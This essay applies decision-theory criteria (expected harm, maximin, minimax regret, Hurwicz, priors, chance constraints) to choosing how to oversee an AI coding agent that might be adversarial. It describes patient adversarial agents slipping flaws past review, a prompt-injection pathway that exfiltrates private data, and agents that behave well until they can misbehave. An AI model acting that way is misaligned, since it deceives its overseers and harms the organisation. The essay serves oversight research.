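In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never raises expected loss. For each possible result *r*, the overseer picks the scheme with the lowest expected loss given *r*, which can't be worse than the scheme they would have picked without looking. Averaging over the results gives:

Σᵣ P(*r*) · minₐ E[*L*(*a*) | *r*] ≤ minₐ E[*L*(*a*)]

The overseer must update by Bayes's rule, and gathering information must not change the state. Information helps only if some result would change the overseer's choice. Suppose a test flags 80% of adversarial agents and 5% of the others. If the prior chance of an adversary is 5%, a flag raises it to 46%, the overseer switches to full review, and having the test lowers the expected loss from 7.6 to 6.6. If the prior is 1%, a flag raises it only to 14%. The overseer would then use spot checks whether or not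 the test flags the agent, so the test does not lower the expected loss.

Wald's rule can reject a useful test. Suppose a perfect test of the agent's state adds 0.01 to the loss. An overseer who runs it can use spot checks on sound and careless agents and refuse adversarial ones, for losses of 2.01, 10.01 and 50.01 respectively. Refusing every agent without testing has a worst-case loss of 50, so the rule ranks it above testing.

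An overseer who follows Wald's rule can even end up refusing free information. Suppose a serious flaw is in one of two modules, nobody knows which, and the team has time to audit only one. If the team picks the module by tossing a coin, it has a 50% chance of missing the flaw and losing 100, so the expected loss is 50 wherever the flaw is. Scrapping the code would mean a loss of 60, so tossing the coin and auditing is better under Wald's rule. But suppose the overseer sees which module the coin picks before the audit starts. In the worst case the flaw is in the other module and the loss is 100, so scrapping the code is now better under the rule. This happens whichever module the coin picks, so an overseer who foresees it would prefer not to see the coin.

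### Plans that people abandon

The audit is also an example of *dynamic inconsistency*, which means choosing a plan and then abandoning it partway through, although nothing has happened that the plan didn't allow for. Overseers who minimise expected harm and update by Bayes's rule never do this. A plan's expected loss at the start is the probability-weighted average of its expected losses after each thing they might learn, so the best plan at the start is still best at every later point they thought possible.

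Minimax regret can be inconsistent too. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, give the example of a student with an exam in two days, which may turn out hard or easy. These payoffs, where higher is better, fit their conditions:

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam |
|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 |
| Play both days | 2 | 8 |

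At the start, the largest regret is 8 for studying both days, 6 for playing and then studying, and 8 for playing both days. The student therefore plays on the first day and plans to study on the second. By then, studying both days is no longer possible. Between the two remaining options, the largest regret is 4 for studying on the second day and 2 for playing, so the student plays again. A team that deploys an agent now and plans to review its code next week could put off the review in the same way.

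The student would study if the regret calculation still included the option that is gone. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping such options in the calculation is necessary to rule out these reversals, and that it is enough when the person learns nothing new. They also cite a 1993 result by Epstein and Le Breton that, under minimal assumptions, only people who maximise expected utility avoid reversals. Regret rules violate one of those assumptions, so there are exceptions. Rules that use a set of priors can be consistent if the set meets a condition called rectangularity, but in practice it often doesn't.

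A defender of Wald's rule could answer that the overseer should apply it once, to whole plans, and then stick to the chosen plan. A written policy could make this work for the audit, but the overseer would then have to go ahead with the audit even when applying the rule again would favor scrapping the code.

### Estimating expected harm in practice

An overseer still has to get the numbers from somewhere. Engineers in aerospace and nuclear power use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which breaks an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI systems.

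Their assessors write out *hazard pathways*, chains of events that lead from something about the system to a harm. In one example, an attacker slips a document with hidden instructions into the files an AI system consults. The system stores it, retrieves it later while answering a routine query, and forwards private data to an outsider. Assessors can work forwards from the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, or backwards from a harm to what would have to happen first. They consider harms the system could cause by succeeding at something dangerous as well as by failing at something important.

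The probability of a pathway is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

In the code-review example, suppose the chance of an adversarial agent is 1%, such an agent has a 30% chance of getting a flaw past review, and someone exploits that flaw 10% of the time. The chance that all three happen is 0.03%. The assessor has to estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps have happened. If reviewers miss only 1% of ordinary bugs and the assessor uses that figure in place of the 30%, the result is thirty times too low. Evidence can come from many sources, such as a red-teaming exercise (a search by people or models for ways to make the system fail). If the exercise gets past a safety filter 30% of the time, the assessor would then judge how well the test conditions match the pathway.

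Assessors choose from bands of likelihood and severity because nobody can estimate either precisely enough to justify exact figures. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten. The six severity levels start at one death or $10 million in damage and go up to 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. If the flaw would cost $1 billion, the pathway above falls in the likelihood band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and the second severity level, which runs from $200 million to $7 billion. A table converts this pair to risk level 3 on a scale from 0 to 9. The pathway's expected loss is $300,000, but other scenarios with the same pair could have expected losses from $20,000 to $7 million.

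Wisakanto and colleagues also depart from expected harm when they summarise the results. When one aspect of a system has several scenarios, their tool reports the highest risk level so that milder scenarios can't dilute it. If team members still disagree after discussion, they use the highest estimates. An overseer minimising expected harm would instead add up the expected losses from all the pathways. A hundred separate pathways like the one above would have a combined expected loss of $30 million, but the highest risk level among them would still be 3. The method provides the estimates needed to calculate expected harm, but the risk level it reports is closer to a worst case.

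### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black. Most would also rather win $100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No probabilities fit both preferences, since the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that black is more likely. The preferences also break the sure-thing principle, because the two choices differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow, and in each choice both bets pay the same on yellow.

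Wald's rule produces these preferences because a bet on red has a one-in-three chance of winning, while a bet on black might have no chance. An overseer might similarly prefer an agent with a well-measured flaw rate to an unfamiliar one with the same expected rate.

Savage was among the people who told Ellsberg they wanted to break the principle. He had also broken it in an earlier puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, then decided that this was a mistake and changed his answer. Whether to correct the preference or the principle is a matter of judgement, and Savage's own reactions show that the principle is less obvious than the businessman example suggests.

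One Bayesian reply is that ambiguity aversion can cost money. Pawitan and Lee imagine someone who dislikes the unknown mixture and so values the bet on black at $30 and the bet on red or yellow at $65. A trader who buys both bets at those prices pays $95 and is certain to win $100, because exactly one bet pays out on any draw. Pawitan and Lee concede that this works only if both bets are on the same draw. When the bets are on separate draws, they don't think the usual preferences are clearly irrational. An overseer choosing a scheme for one agent is closer to that second case.

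Another reply is that expected harm does distinguish known chances from unknown ones, but only when there is more to learn. After a few draws from the urn (with each ball put back), a Bayesian would change the probability of black and leave that of red at one in three. Similarly, a 1% estimate of the chance of an adversary leads to the same scheme today whether it is a guess or rests on good data. But a test could change the guess much more, so the test is worth more when the estimate is a guess.

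### Priors that evidence doesn't settle

Sometimes no such test exists. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. If the adversary is patient, the ten thousand reviewed changes from earlier are equally probable under both, so the ratio is 1 and an overseer who started at 1% stays at 1%. Savage expected that enough evidence would bring different opinions together, but granted that some reasonable opinions would still differ. Pawitan and Lee observe that he also said nothing about how to choose a prior.

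Bayesians can answer that an overseer often doesn't need a precise probability that the AI is an adversary. Board members who put the chance at 1%, 5% and 20% would all choose spot checks. But members who say 1%, 30% and 90% would choose three different schemes, and if no evidence can change their estimates, the board can't use expected harm to settle the disagreement. They could still look for a situation in which an adversary and an honest agent would behave differently.

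An overseer who wants more caution can keep the expected-harm criterion and give large losses more weight. Anderson and Zachary show that the worst-case rule is the limit of expected utility as risk aversion grows without bound. Suppose the badness of a loss *L* is e^(*kL*), where a larger *k* means more risk aversion. In the code-review example, with the chance of an adversary still at 1%, full review becomes better than spot checks once each extra 10 units of loss makes an outcome about 1.6 times as bad. Refusal becomes the best choice only when each extra 10 units makes it 100 times as bad. An overseer who refuses to deploy at a 1% risk can ask whether they really dislike losses that much.

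### Losses nobody has seen

Expected harm is weakest as a criterion when losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose a code change has a 1 in 5 chance of causing a loss of 10, a 1 in 25 chance of 100, a 1 in 125 chance of 1,000, and so on. Each loss is ten times as large as the one before but only a fifth as likely, so it adds twice as much to the expected loss. If losses can't exceed a million, the expected loss per change is 126. If they can reach a trillion, it is 8,190. A record of ten thousand changes would probably contain no loss above a million in either case, so it would give the overseer little evidence about which figure is right. With no upper limit, the expected loss is infinite.

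Savage's axioms rule out infinite expected harm, because they imply that utility is bounded. Real harm is bounded too, if only because there are finitely many people to hurt. But the bound may be so high that expected harm still depends almost entirely on events that have never happened.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for global catastrophes, a probability far below 1% can still mean substantial expected harm, so decision-makers don't need a precise probability to take the risk seriously. That is a good reason to look into a risk, but comparing two schemes usually requires a more precise estimate. A one-in-ten-million chance of 500 million deaths is 50 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance is half a death. An expensive safeguard might be worth buying only in the first case. Wisakanto and colleagues list the difficulty of telling low probabilities apart as a limitation of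 their method.

The best Bayesian reply may be that a failure record provides little evidence about losses too rare to appear in it, but the overseer can analyze which steps a trillion-unit loss would require and whether any safeguard blocks them. If the agent has no access to payment systems, for example, the overseer can assign a lower probability to every pathway that runs through them without waiting for a failure. Wald's rule doesn't avoid the problem, since it also requires a figure for the largest possible loss.

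## The case for regret

Savage proposed regret because Wald's rule can let losses that no scheme could avoid decide between schemes. Regret counts only the avoidable part of each loss. Anderson and Zachary describe the extreme case, a disaster in which every option does badly. Suppose that, in the code-review example, an attack through a supplier would cause the firm a loss of 1,000 under spot checks, 1,001 under full review and 1,002 under no deployment. Wald's rule would then pick spot checks because they lose one unit less than full review in that state, even though they lose 50 more than no deployment if the agent is adversarial. The regrets in the new state are only 0, 1 and 2, so minimax regret still picks full review.

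Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely states, three options and losses drawn independently between 0 and 1. The average loss was about 0.343 under Wald's rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Someone who knew that the states were equally likely could minimise expected loss and get 0.325, so minimax regret avoided about four fifths of the extra loss that Wald's rule incurred by ignoring the probabilities. But an overseer who thinks one state has a 1% chance could lose much more by ignoring the probabilities.

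Minimax regret also provides a guarantee. According to *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023), a rule with small maximum regret is near-optimal in every state. Full review, for instance, is never more than 13 worse than the best scheme. The same limit applies to expected losses, whatever the prior π:

Σₛ π(*s*) · *L*(*a*, *s*) − min_b Σₛ π(*s*) · *L*(*b*, *s*) ≤ maxₛ *R*(*a*, *s*)

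This holds because no single scheme can do better on average than choosing the best scheme separately in each state. For the three board members who put the chance of an adversary at 1%, 30% and 90%, the expected loss from full review is 12, 0 and 5.5 higher than from their favourite scheme. The first member would expect refusing to deploy to lose 46 more than their favourite, and the third would expect spot checks to lose 40 more than theirs. This may be the best argument for regret when a group has to agree on a scheme but can't agree on a prior. It is less persuasive for the first member alone, who would be accepting an extra expected loss of 12 on every deployment to satisfy people with different beliefs.

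### What separates regret from the other criteria

Stoye (2011) derived the main decision criteria from axioms in a single framework, which makes it easier to see where they differ. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, list ten conditions that only minimax regret satisfies together. Several are familiar from Savage, including the requirement that preferences over a given menu of schemes form an ordering. Another favours hedging by requiring that, if two schemes are equally good, choosing between them by lottery is at least as good as either.

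*Independence* is the axiom that separates minimax regret from Wald's rule. It says that if the overseer mixes every scheme with the same alternative, in the same proportions, the ranking should stay the same. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the team's scheme takes effect or its parent company imposes a policy of its own. The parent's policy would lose 100 if the agent is sound or careless and 0 if it is adversarial. Averaging over the coin toss gives these losses:

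| Scheme | Sound | Careless | Adversarial | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks | 51 | 55 | 50 | **55** | 25 |
| Full review | 57.5 | 59 | 30 | 59 | **6.5** |
| No deployment | 75 | 75 | 25 | 75 | 24 |

Under Wald's rule the ranking is now reversed, even though the parent's policy is the same whichever scheme the team picks. The regrets have all halved, so their order is unchanged. The ranking by expected harm doesn't change either.

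Here, expected harm can't satisfy the axiom of *symmetry*, the idea that nothing marks one state as likelier than another. Assigning equal probabilities doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how finely the overseer divides the states. If each column of the original code-review table has a probability of one third, full review has the lowest expected loss, at 31. If the overseer splits the sound agent into ten kinds with identical losses and gives all twelve states equal probability, spot checks have the lowest, at about 11. Minimax regret gives the same answer either way.

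Symmetry is appropriate when the overseer has no idea which state is more likely. An overseer with good evidence that adversarial agents are rare should reject it, because accepting it would mean ignoring that evidence. The overseer can use some of the evidence by calculating regret over a set of priors or by weighting those priors, but those are different criteria.

The remaining important difference is the effect of adding a new scheme to the options. Under expected harm, this never changes how the other schemes rank. Under minimax regret, it can change their ranking, with results that are hard to defend, but only if the new scheme does strictly better than every existing one in at least one state.

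### Handing over part of the work

So far the overseer has had to choose one scheme for everything. Manski argues that a planner who doesn't know whether a new policy is better should often apply it to only part of the population. An organisation can do the same with an AI system by giving it some tasks and leaving the rest to current practice.

Suppose current practice is worth 0 per task and the AI system is worth somewhere between −3 and +1. The organisation hands over a share *z* of its tasks. If the system is worth +1, the organisation should have handed over all of them, so the regret is 1 − *z*. If the system is worth −3, it should have handed over none, so the regret is 3*z*. Values in between produce smaller regrets, so only the two extremes matter.

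| Share handed over | Regret if worth +1 | Regret if worth −3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.75** |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The largest regret is smallest where the two are equal. Setting 1 − *z* = 3*z* gives *z* = 25%, with a largest regret of 0.75. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives the general formula for a known current practice worth *W* and an innovation worth between *L* and *U*, where *W* lies between the two:

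share for the innovation = (*U* − *W*) / (*U* − *L*)

Under Wald's rule, the organisation would hand over no tasks, because handing over any share could leave it worse off than it is now. Under expected value, it would hand over either every task or none. If the only possible values are −3 and +1, it would hand over every task once the probability of +1 exceeds 75%, and none below that. Manski notes that an expected-value planner may also split the population, but only if welfare isn't proportional to the outcomes. An organisation that minded a large loss more than proportionally could therefore have a reason to split its tasks.

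*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies planners whose data reveal only part of what they need to know. It proves that in this setting, maximin rules, which judge each option by its worst case, keep the status quo whatever the data show. Minimax regret rules do respond to the data, though more than one rule may minimise the largest regret.

If the organisation can't split its tasks, it should keep current practice, because the largest regret from handing over nothing (1) is smaller than that from handing over everything (3). *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives the general rule that a planner who uses minimax regret and can't split the population adopts an innovation only if they would otherwise have given it to at least half the population. Splitting can also help in the code-review example. If the firm's losses were proportional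 to the share of changes under each scheme, sending about 6% to spot checks and the rest to full review would lower the largest regret from 13 to about 12.3.

The share also changes as the organisation learns. In Manski's hypothetical example, a school district knows that students complete an average of 2.7 of four high-school grades. It knows nothing about the effects of a summer preparatory programme it is considering, so the average with the programme could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Under the formula, 32.5% of students get the programme. A year later, 90% of those students have completed their first grade, so the average must be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the next group's share rises to 40%. Further results raise it to 50%, then 70%, then 100% once the average is known to be 3.1. Each group gets the allocation with the smallest maximum regret given what the district knows at the time, so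 no group has to accept a worse allocation to help later groups learn.

This seems a sensible way to introduce an AI system whose mistakes become visible, but it works less well if the system might be a patient adversary. Early successes would not then justify raising the lower limit of −3, so the share should stay at 25%.

The case for splitting also depends on harm being confined to the tasks handed over. Manski's counterexample is carbon emissions, which affect the whole planet wherever they occur. Similarly, if a bad AI system could steal the organisation's credentials while doing a quarter of the tasks, limiting it to that quarter might not reduce the harm. Suppose a bad system does 3 units of harm per task across the whole organisation, however few tasks it gets. Handing over any share then has a largest regret of at least 3, compared with 1 for handing over nothing, so minimax regret,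 like Wald's rule, favours handing over nothing.

Fixed costs can have the same effect. If setting up the system costs the equivalent of 0.5 per task regardless of the share, the largest regret is 0.5 for handing over nothing and 0.875 for the best positive share. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski 2008) therefore makes an exception for large fixed costs, and another for moral objections. If the tasks are benefit claims, two people with identical claims may object to getting different decisions because one claim went to a machine. Random assignment gives them the same chance of going to the machine, but they are still treated differently. Governments accept this in random tax audits and airport screening, and the objection hardly arises for code changes.

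### Regret as a training objective

Researchers have tested regret experimentally, but as a way to train AI systems, not to choose how to oversee them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's main example, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well as one that has learned to find cheese. The difference becomes obvious only when the cheese is somewhere else.

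Each maze layout is a level, and a level is revealing if the mouse can earn much less reward there by pursuing the wrong goal than by pursuing the right one. Ordinary training optimises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Regret-based training adds an adversary that looks for levels where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and the mouse is then trained on those levels.

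The first theorem concerns ordinary training that stops within ε of the best average reward, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. If the share of revealing levels is no larger than ε, training can produce a mouse that pursues the wrong goal perfectly. With 1% revealing levels, ignoring the cheese lowers the average reward by at most 0.01, so training that is accurate only to 0.02 could miss the problem. The theorem shows only that this can happen. The second theorem shows that any mouse whose maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible is also within ε of the best expected reward on any mix of the available levels. If the mouse ignored the cheese, the adversary could choose more levels that exposed this.

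Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained mice in three grid worlds:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the true goal is the cheese and the wrong goal is the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the two are usually in the same place, and the wrong goal is the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns rewards by opening chests with keys. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so it may learn to collect far more than it needs when they are plentiful.

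The share of revealing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to produce the right behaviour in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Longer training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish at very low shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less to prevent misgeneralisation than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

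Regret-based training generally worked with much rarer revealing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were revealing, and some worked with fewer. The strongest combination used exact regrets and an adversary that could make edited copies of difficult levels, and it was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested. At 0%, the adversary had no revealing levels to copy, so it needed edits that could create them.

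The exact regrets came from an algorithm that solved each maze, which would not be available for most real tasks. The more realistic method estimated the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the mouse had ever earned there. This worked badly in Keys and Chests. Chests are rare in the revealing levels, so a mouse is unlikely to earn a high reward there by chance, and the estimate could be far too low. The adversary then underestimated the regret and failed to favour the levels the mouse most needed. With these estimates, the more flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

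In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider the training equivalent of Wald's rule, in which the adversary looks for levels with the lowest reward instead of the highest regret. They prove that this can also lead to goal misgeneralisation if some levels offer little reward to any policy. In practice the results were worse, because the adversary in Cheese in the Corner favoured mazes where walls made the cheese unreachable. These made up about 80% of its collection for most training mixes, compared with no more than about 18% of randomly generated levels. The mice learned little from them and performed badly even in ordinary mazes. Savage's regret criterion was meant to fix this fault, since no policy can avoid the loss when the cheese is unreachable.

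The theorems themselves don't transfer to a choice between oversight schemes. In the main version, the mouse can see the whole maze before it acts, so a single policy can be optimal in every level and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. An overseer has to choose a scheme without seeing whether the agent is adversarial, and in the code-review example the smallest possible maximum regret is 13. The study also assumes that training gives correct rewards in revealing levels, and an overseer who can't recognise a planted flaw would have no equivalent of those rewards.

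The difficulty of estimating regret does transfer. An overseer can sometimes measure a scheme's loss by running it, but the scheme's regret also depends on what the best alternative would have achieved. If no one has tried that alternative, or even thought of it, the overseer will probably underestimate the regret, as the adversary did in Keys and Chests.

### How an unchosen option changes the decision

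Suppose someone on the team proposes a long investigation before the agent touches any code. It would have a loss of 90 if the agent is sound or careless, mostly from delay. If the agent is adversarial, the investigation would expose it and help the firm protect its other systems, leaving a loss of only 5. The smallest losses in the three columns are now 2, 10 and 5, so the regrets become:

| Scheme | Sound | Careless | Adversarial | Largest regret |
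|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks | 0 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Full review | 13 | 8 | 55 | 55 |
| No deployment | 48 | 40 | 45 | **48** |
| Long investigation | 88 | 80 | 0 | 88 |

The minimax regret choice switches from full review to no deployment, even though neither scheme has changed and the investigation itself isn't chosen. The choices under the other two criteria stay the same, since spot checks still have the lowest expected loss and no deployment still has the smallest worst-case loss.

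Adding an option can also make the choice less cautious. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) gives the example of a delivery robot that has fallen down some stairs and does not know whether it broke one of its cupcakes or ten. It can continue, go back for new ones, or stop and check. Under minimax regret, the robot should check. If it can also take a gamble with twice the gains and losses of continuing, it should continue without checking, even though it does not take the new gamble.

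Defenders of regret can answer that the new option is informative. Before the investigation was available, the firm could not avoid losing 50 to an adversarial agent. Now it could lose only 5, so a scheme that loses 60 falls further short of what is possible. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this kind of dependence on the menu to identify when someone perceives ambiguity. On that view, this dependence is part of how a person without a prior chooses, and not necessarily a mistake.

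Not every new option can have this effect. Gulko and Leung recount an experiment in which 36% of people chose a pen over $6 in cash. When the experimenters offered another group an unattractive second pen as well, 46% chose the first pen. An option that is worse than an existing one in every state can't cause such a shift under minimax regret, because it doesn't change the best result in any state.

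But this defence doesn't explain why refusing to deploy should benefit. Full review has the smaller maximum regret when the team compares it with each of the other three schemes separately. It loses only when refusal and the investigation are both available. In a direct comparison, the investigation has a maximum regret of 40 and refusal has 45. It seems odd that an investigation nobody will carry out should count in favour of refusal, which is worse than the investigation by the same criterion.

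Comparing schemes in pairs can't replace comparing the full menu, because the pairwise results can form a cycle, as Anderson and Zachary point out. Suppose three schemes have losses of (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 1) in three states. The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. In each pair, the winner's maximum regret is 2 and the loser's is 3.

Menu dependence is also a practical problem because people can exploit it. Anderson and Zachary warn of this problem when planners choose between projects proposed by different firms. In the code-review example, an opponent of deployment could propose the long investigation without intending to carry it out. The result would depend on the claim that the investigation reduces the loss from an adversarial agent to 5. If the true figure were above 12, full review would still have the smallest maximum regret.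 The team might not check that figure carefully, since it doesn't plan to use the scheme.

A team could reduce this risk by choosing the eligible schemes before anyone estimates their losses, and by including only those it has the money and authority to carry out. It would still have to decide whether the investigation qualifies. If finance would approve the investigation only after an incident, for example, the team could reasonably include it or leave it out, and that decision would determine whether the agent gets deployed.

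## Rules that combine the worst case with the average

An overseer can use one of several rules that give the worst case some weight without relying on it alone, instead of pure worst-case reasoning, expected harm or regret. Each rule has at least one setting that the overseer must choose, and in the code-review example, changing the setting can change which scheme ranks first.

### Weighing the best case against the worst

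In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results. In terms of losses, with a weight *h* on the worst case:

score(*a*) = *h* · maxₛ *L*(*a*, *s*) + (1 − *h*) · minₛ *L*(*a*, *s*)

A weight of 1 gives Wald's rule, and a weight of 0 counts only the best case. In the code-review example, with a weight of *h*, the scores are 2 + 98*h* for spot checks, 15 + 45*h* for full review and 50 for no deployment. Spot checks have the lowest score when *h* is below about 0.245, full review when *h* is between about 0.245 and 0.778, and no deployment when *h* is higher.

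These thresholds are close to the 24% and 78% from the expected-harm calculation. Both review schemes do best with a sound agent and worst with an adversarial one, so a weight of *h* has nearly the same effect as a probability *h* that the agent is adversarial. But the weight reflects how cautious the overseer is, so evidence about the agent is no reason to change it.

The careless column has no effect on the scores. If spot checks lost 99 instead of 10 with a careless agent, their score would be the same at every weight. Hurwicz had an argument for ignoring such middle cases, which Pettigrew (2020), in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, reconstructs from four conditions:

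- Preferences are transitive.
- An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and one that is strictly better in every state is strictly better overall.
- Only the results matter, not which state each belongs to.
- If two options don't distinguish between two states, merging those states doesn't change how the options compare.

Suppose one scheme loses 2, 2 and 100 in three states, and another loses 100, 100 and 2. Each scheme loses the same amount in the first two states, so the overseer can merge them, which leaves losses of (2, 100) and (100, 2). These are the same losses in a different order, so the schemes are equally good. But (100, 100, 2) is also a reordering of (2, 100, 100), so (2, 2, 100) and (2, 100, 100) are equally good, and so is any scheme with a middle loss between 2 and 100.

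That conclusion is hard to accept, because (2, 2, 100) dominates (2, 100, 100). Pettigrew points out that the four conditions become contradictory if the overseer also insists on strictly preferring a dominating scheme. An overseer can partly avoid this problem by removing dominated schemes before scoring, but the rule will still ignore middle cases among the rest. One reader of the post concluded that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weight middle cases.

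Pettigrew, like the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, blames the merging condition. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) drops it and weights each result by its rank, from best to worst. With equal weights, the rule ranks options as if all states were equally probable, so the choice again depends on how finely the overseer divides the states, a dependence the merging condition would have prevented.

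### Using a set of priors

A safety board might agree that the chance of an adversarial agent is between 1% and 40% without being able to agree on a figure. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, provide the best-known rule for such cases. The overseer calculates each scheme's expected loss under every prior π in a set *C*, and judges the scheme by the largest:

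choose *a* to minimise max over π in *C* of Σₛ π(*s*) · *L*(*a*, *s*)

If the set contains a single prior, this is the expected-harm criterion. If it contains every possible prior, it is Wald's rule. The expected losses in the code-review example, with sound agents still ten times as common as careless ones, are:

| Scheme | 1% adversarial | 10% adversarial | 40% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks | 3.7 | 12.5 | 41.6 |
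| Full review | 15.7 | 19.7 | 33.2 |
| No deployment | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the board's range is 1% to 10%, spot checks have the lowest worst-case expected loss, at 12.5. If the range is 1% to 40%, full review has the lowest, at 33.2. The board would refuse to deploy only if the range extended above about 78%.

In this table only the top of the range matters, because both review schemes get worse as an adversary becomes more likely. A board that says "1% to 40%" therefore makes the same choice as one that says "40%". In other cases the top of the range may not settle the choice, because different schemes can have different worst priors. If the codebase might contain a serious flaw that only the agent would find, refusal does worst under priors that make the flaw likely, while spot checks do worst under priors that make an adversary likely. There may then be no single prior that gives the same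 ranking as the rule, which is how the rule can accommodate the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's central axiom weakens independence, the condition that Wald's rule violated in the example of the parent company's policy. It requires the ranking of schemes to stay the same only when the overseer mixes every scheme with an alternative whose result is the same in every state. The parent company's policy lost 100 or 0 depending on the agent, so the axiom doesn't cover it.

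Before turning to the worst prior, a board can check whether its options rank the same way under every prior. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2010) calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. With a range of 1% to 40%, full review beats refusal under every prior, so nobody on the board has grounds to prefer refusal. Only the ranking of spot checks and full review depends on the prior, so the board needs the more cautious rule just for that comparison.

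### Separating beliefs from caution

A board that reports a range of 1% to 40% may have little evidence, or it may have good evidence and want to be careful. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep these apart. Their decision maker assigns each prior π a probability μ(π), and then applies an increasing function φ to the expected utility under each prior before averaging:

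*V*(*a*) = Σ μ(π) · φ(expected utility of *a* under π), summed over the priors π

The probabilities μ describe what the person believes, and the shape of φ describes how much they dislike not knowing which prior is right. If φ is a straight line, they maximise expected utility. If it is concave (it flattens as utility rises), they prefer schemes whose expected results vary less between priors. Klibanoff and colleagues show that Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is the case in which this aversion is infinite.

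Suppose the overseer thinks 1% and 40% are equally likely to be the right figure. A plain average gives an expected loss of 22.7 for spot checks and 24.4 for full review, so spot checks are better. Now suppose the overseer keeps the same beliefs but squares each expected loss before averaging, which penalises large losses more. The average is then about 874 for spot checks and 673 for full review, so full review is better.

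Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive this kind of rule from axioms for a person who believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. That assumption fits uncertainty about bug rates better than uncertainty about a patient adversary.

Halpern and Leung also attach numbers to priors, but apply them to regret. Their rule, *minimax weighted expected regret*, gives each prior a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one prior at 1. It multiplies a scheme's expected regret under each prior by that prior's weight and judges the scheme by the largest product. With priors of 1% and 40%, both at weight 1, the largest expected regret is 20 for spot checks, 12.5 for full review and 46.8 for no deployment, so full review is best. If the 40% prior's weight falls below about 0.63, spot checks become best.

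Evidence can lower that weight. After each observation, a prior's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to that observation, and then all the weights are rescaled so that the highest is 1. Suppose the two priors are hypotheses about how often a training process produces adversarial agents, and a conclusive audit finds that another agent from the same process isn't adversarial. This result had a 99% chance under the 1% prior and a 60% chance under the 40% prior, so the weight of the 40% prior falls to about 0.61, which is just low enough to switch the choice to spot checks.

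A decision-maker using a plain set of priors can't learn in this way. In Halpern and Leung's example of the robot with the cupcakes, someone tells the robot that the first 990 of its 1,000 cakes are intact, which makes it much less likely that ten are broken. But if the robot only updates each hypothesis separately, "one is broken" and "ten are broken" still count equally. With weights, the choice approaches the one that minimizes expected harm as evidence accumulates, provided that the process generating the observations doesn't change. An agent that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave doesn't meet that condition.

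### Setting limits

An overseer can set a limit on the bad results instead of averaging them with the good ones. A *chance constraint* excludes any scheme with more than a given probability of a loss above a given size. The overseer then chooses the remaining scheme with the smallest expected loss.

Suppose the limit is a 0.5% chance of a loss above 75, and the losses in the code-review table are exact. Spot checks have a 1% chance of losing 100, so they exceed the limit. Neither full review nor refusal can lose more than 60, and full review has the smaller expected loss, so the overseer chooses full review. This rule is easy to explain to people who have to approve a deployment, and it still counts the ordinary losses from each scheme.

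However, the choice changes abruptly at the limit. If the chance of an adversary were 0.4%, spot checks would meet the constraint and be chosen. The constraint also treats a loss of 76 the same as a loss of 76,000. It still depends on a probability, so someone who can't tell whether the chance of an adversary is 0.1% or 1% can't tell whether spot checks are allowed.

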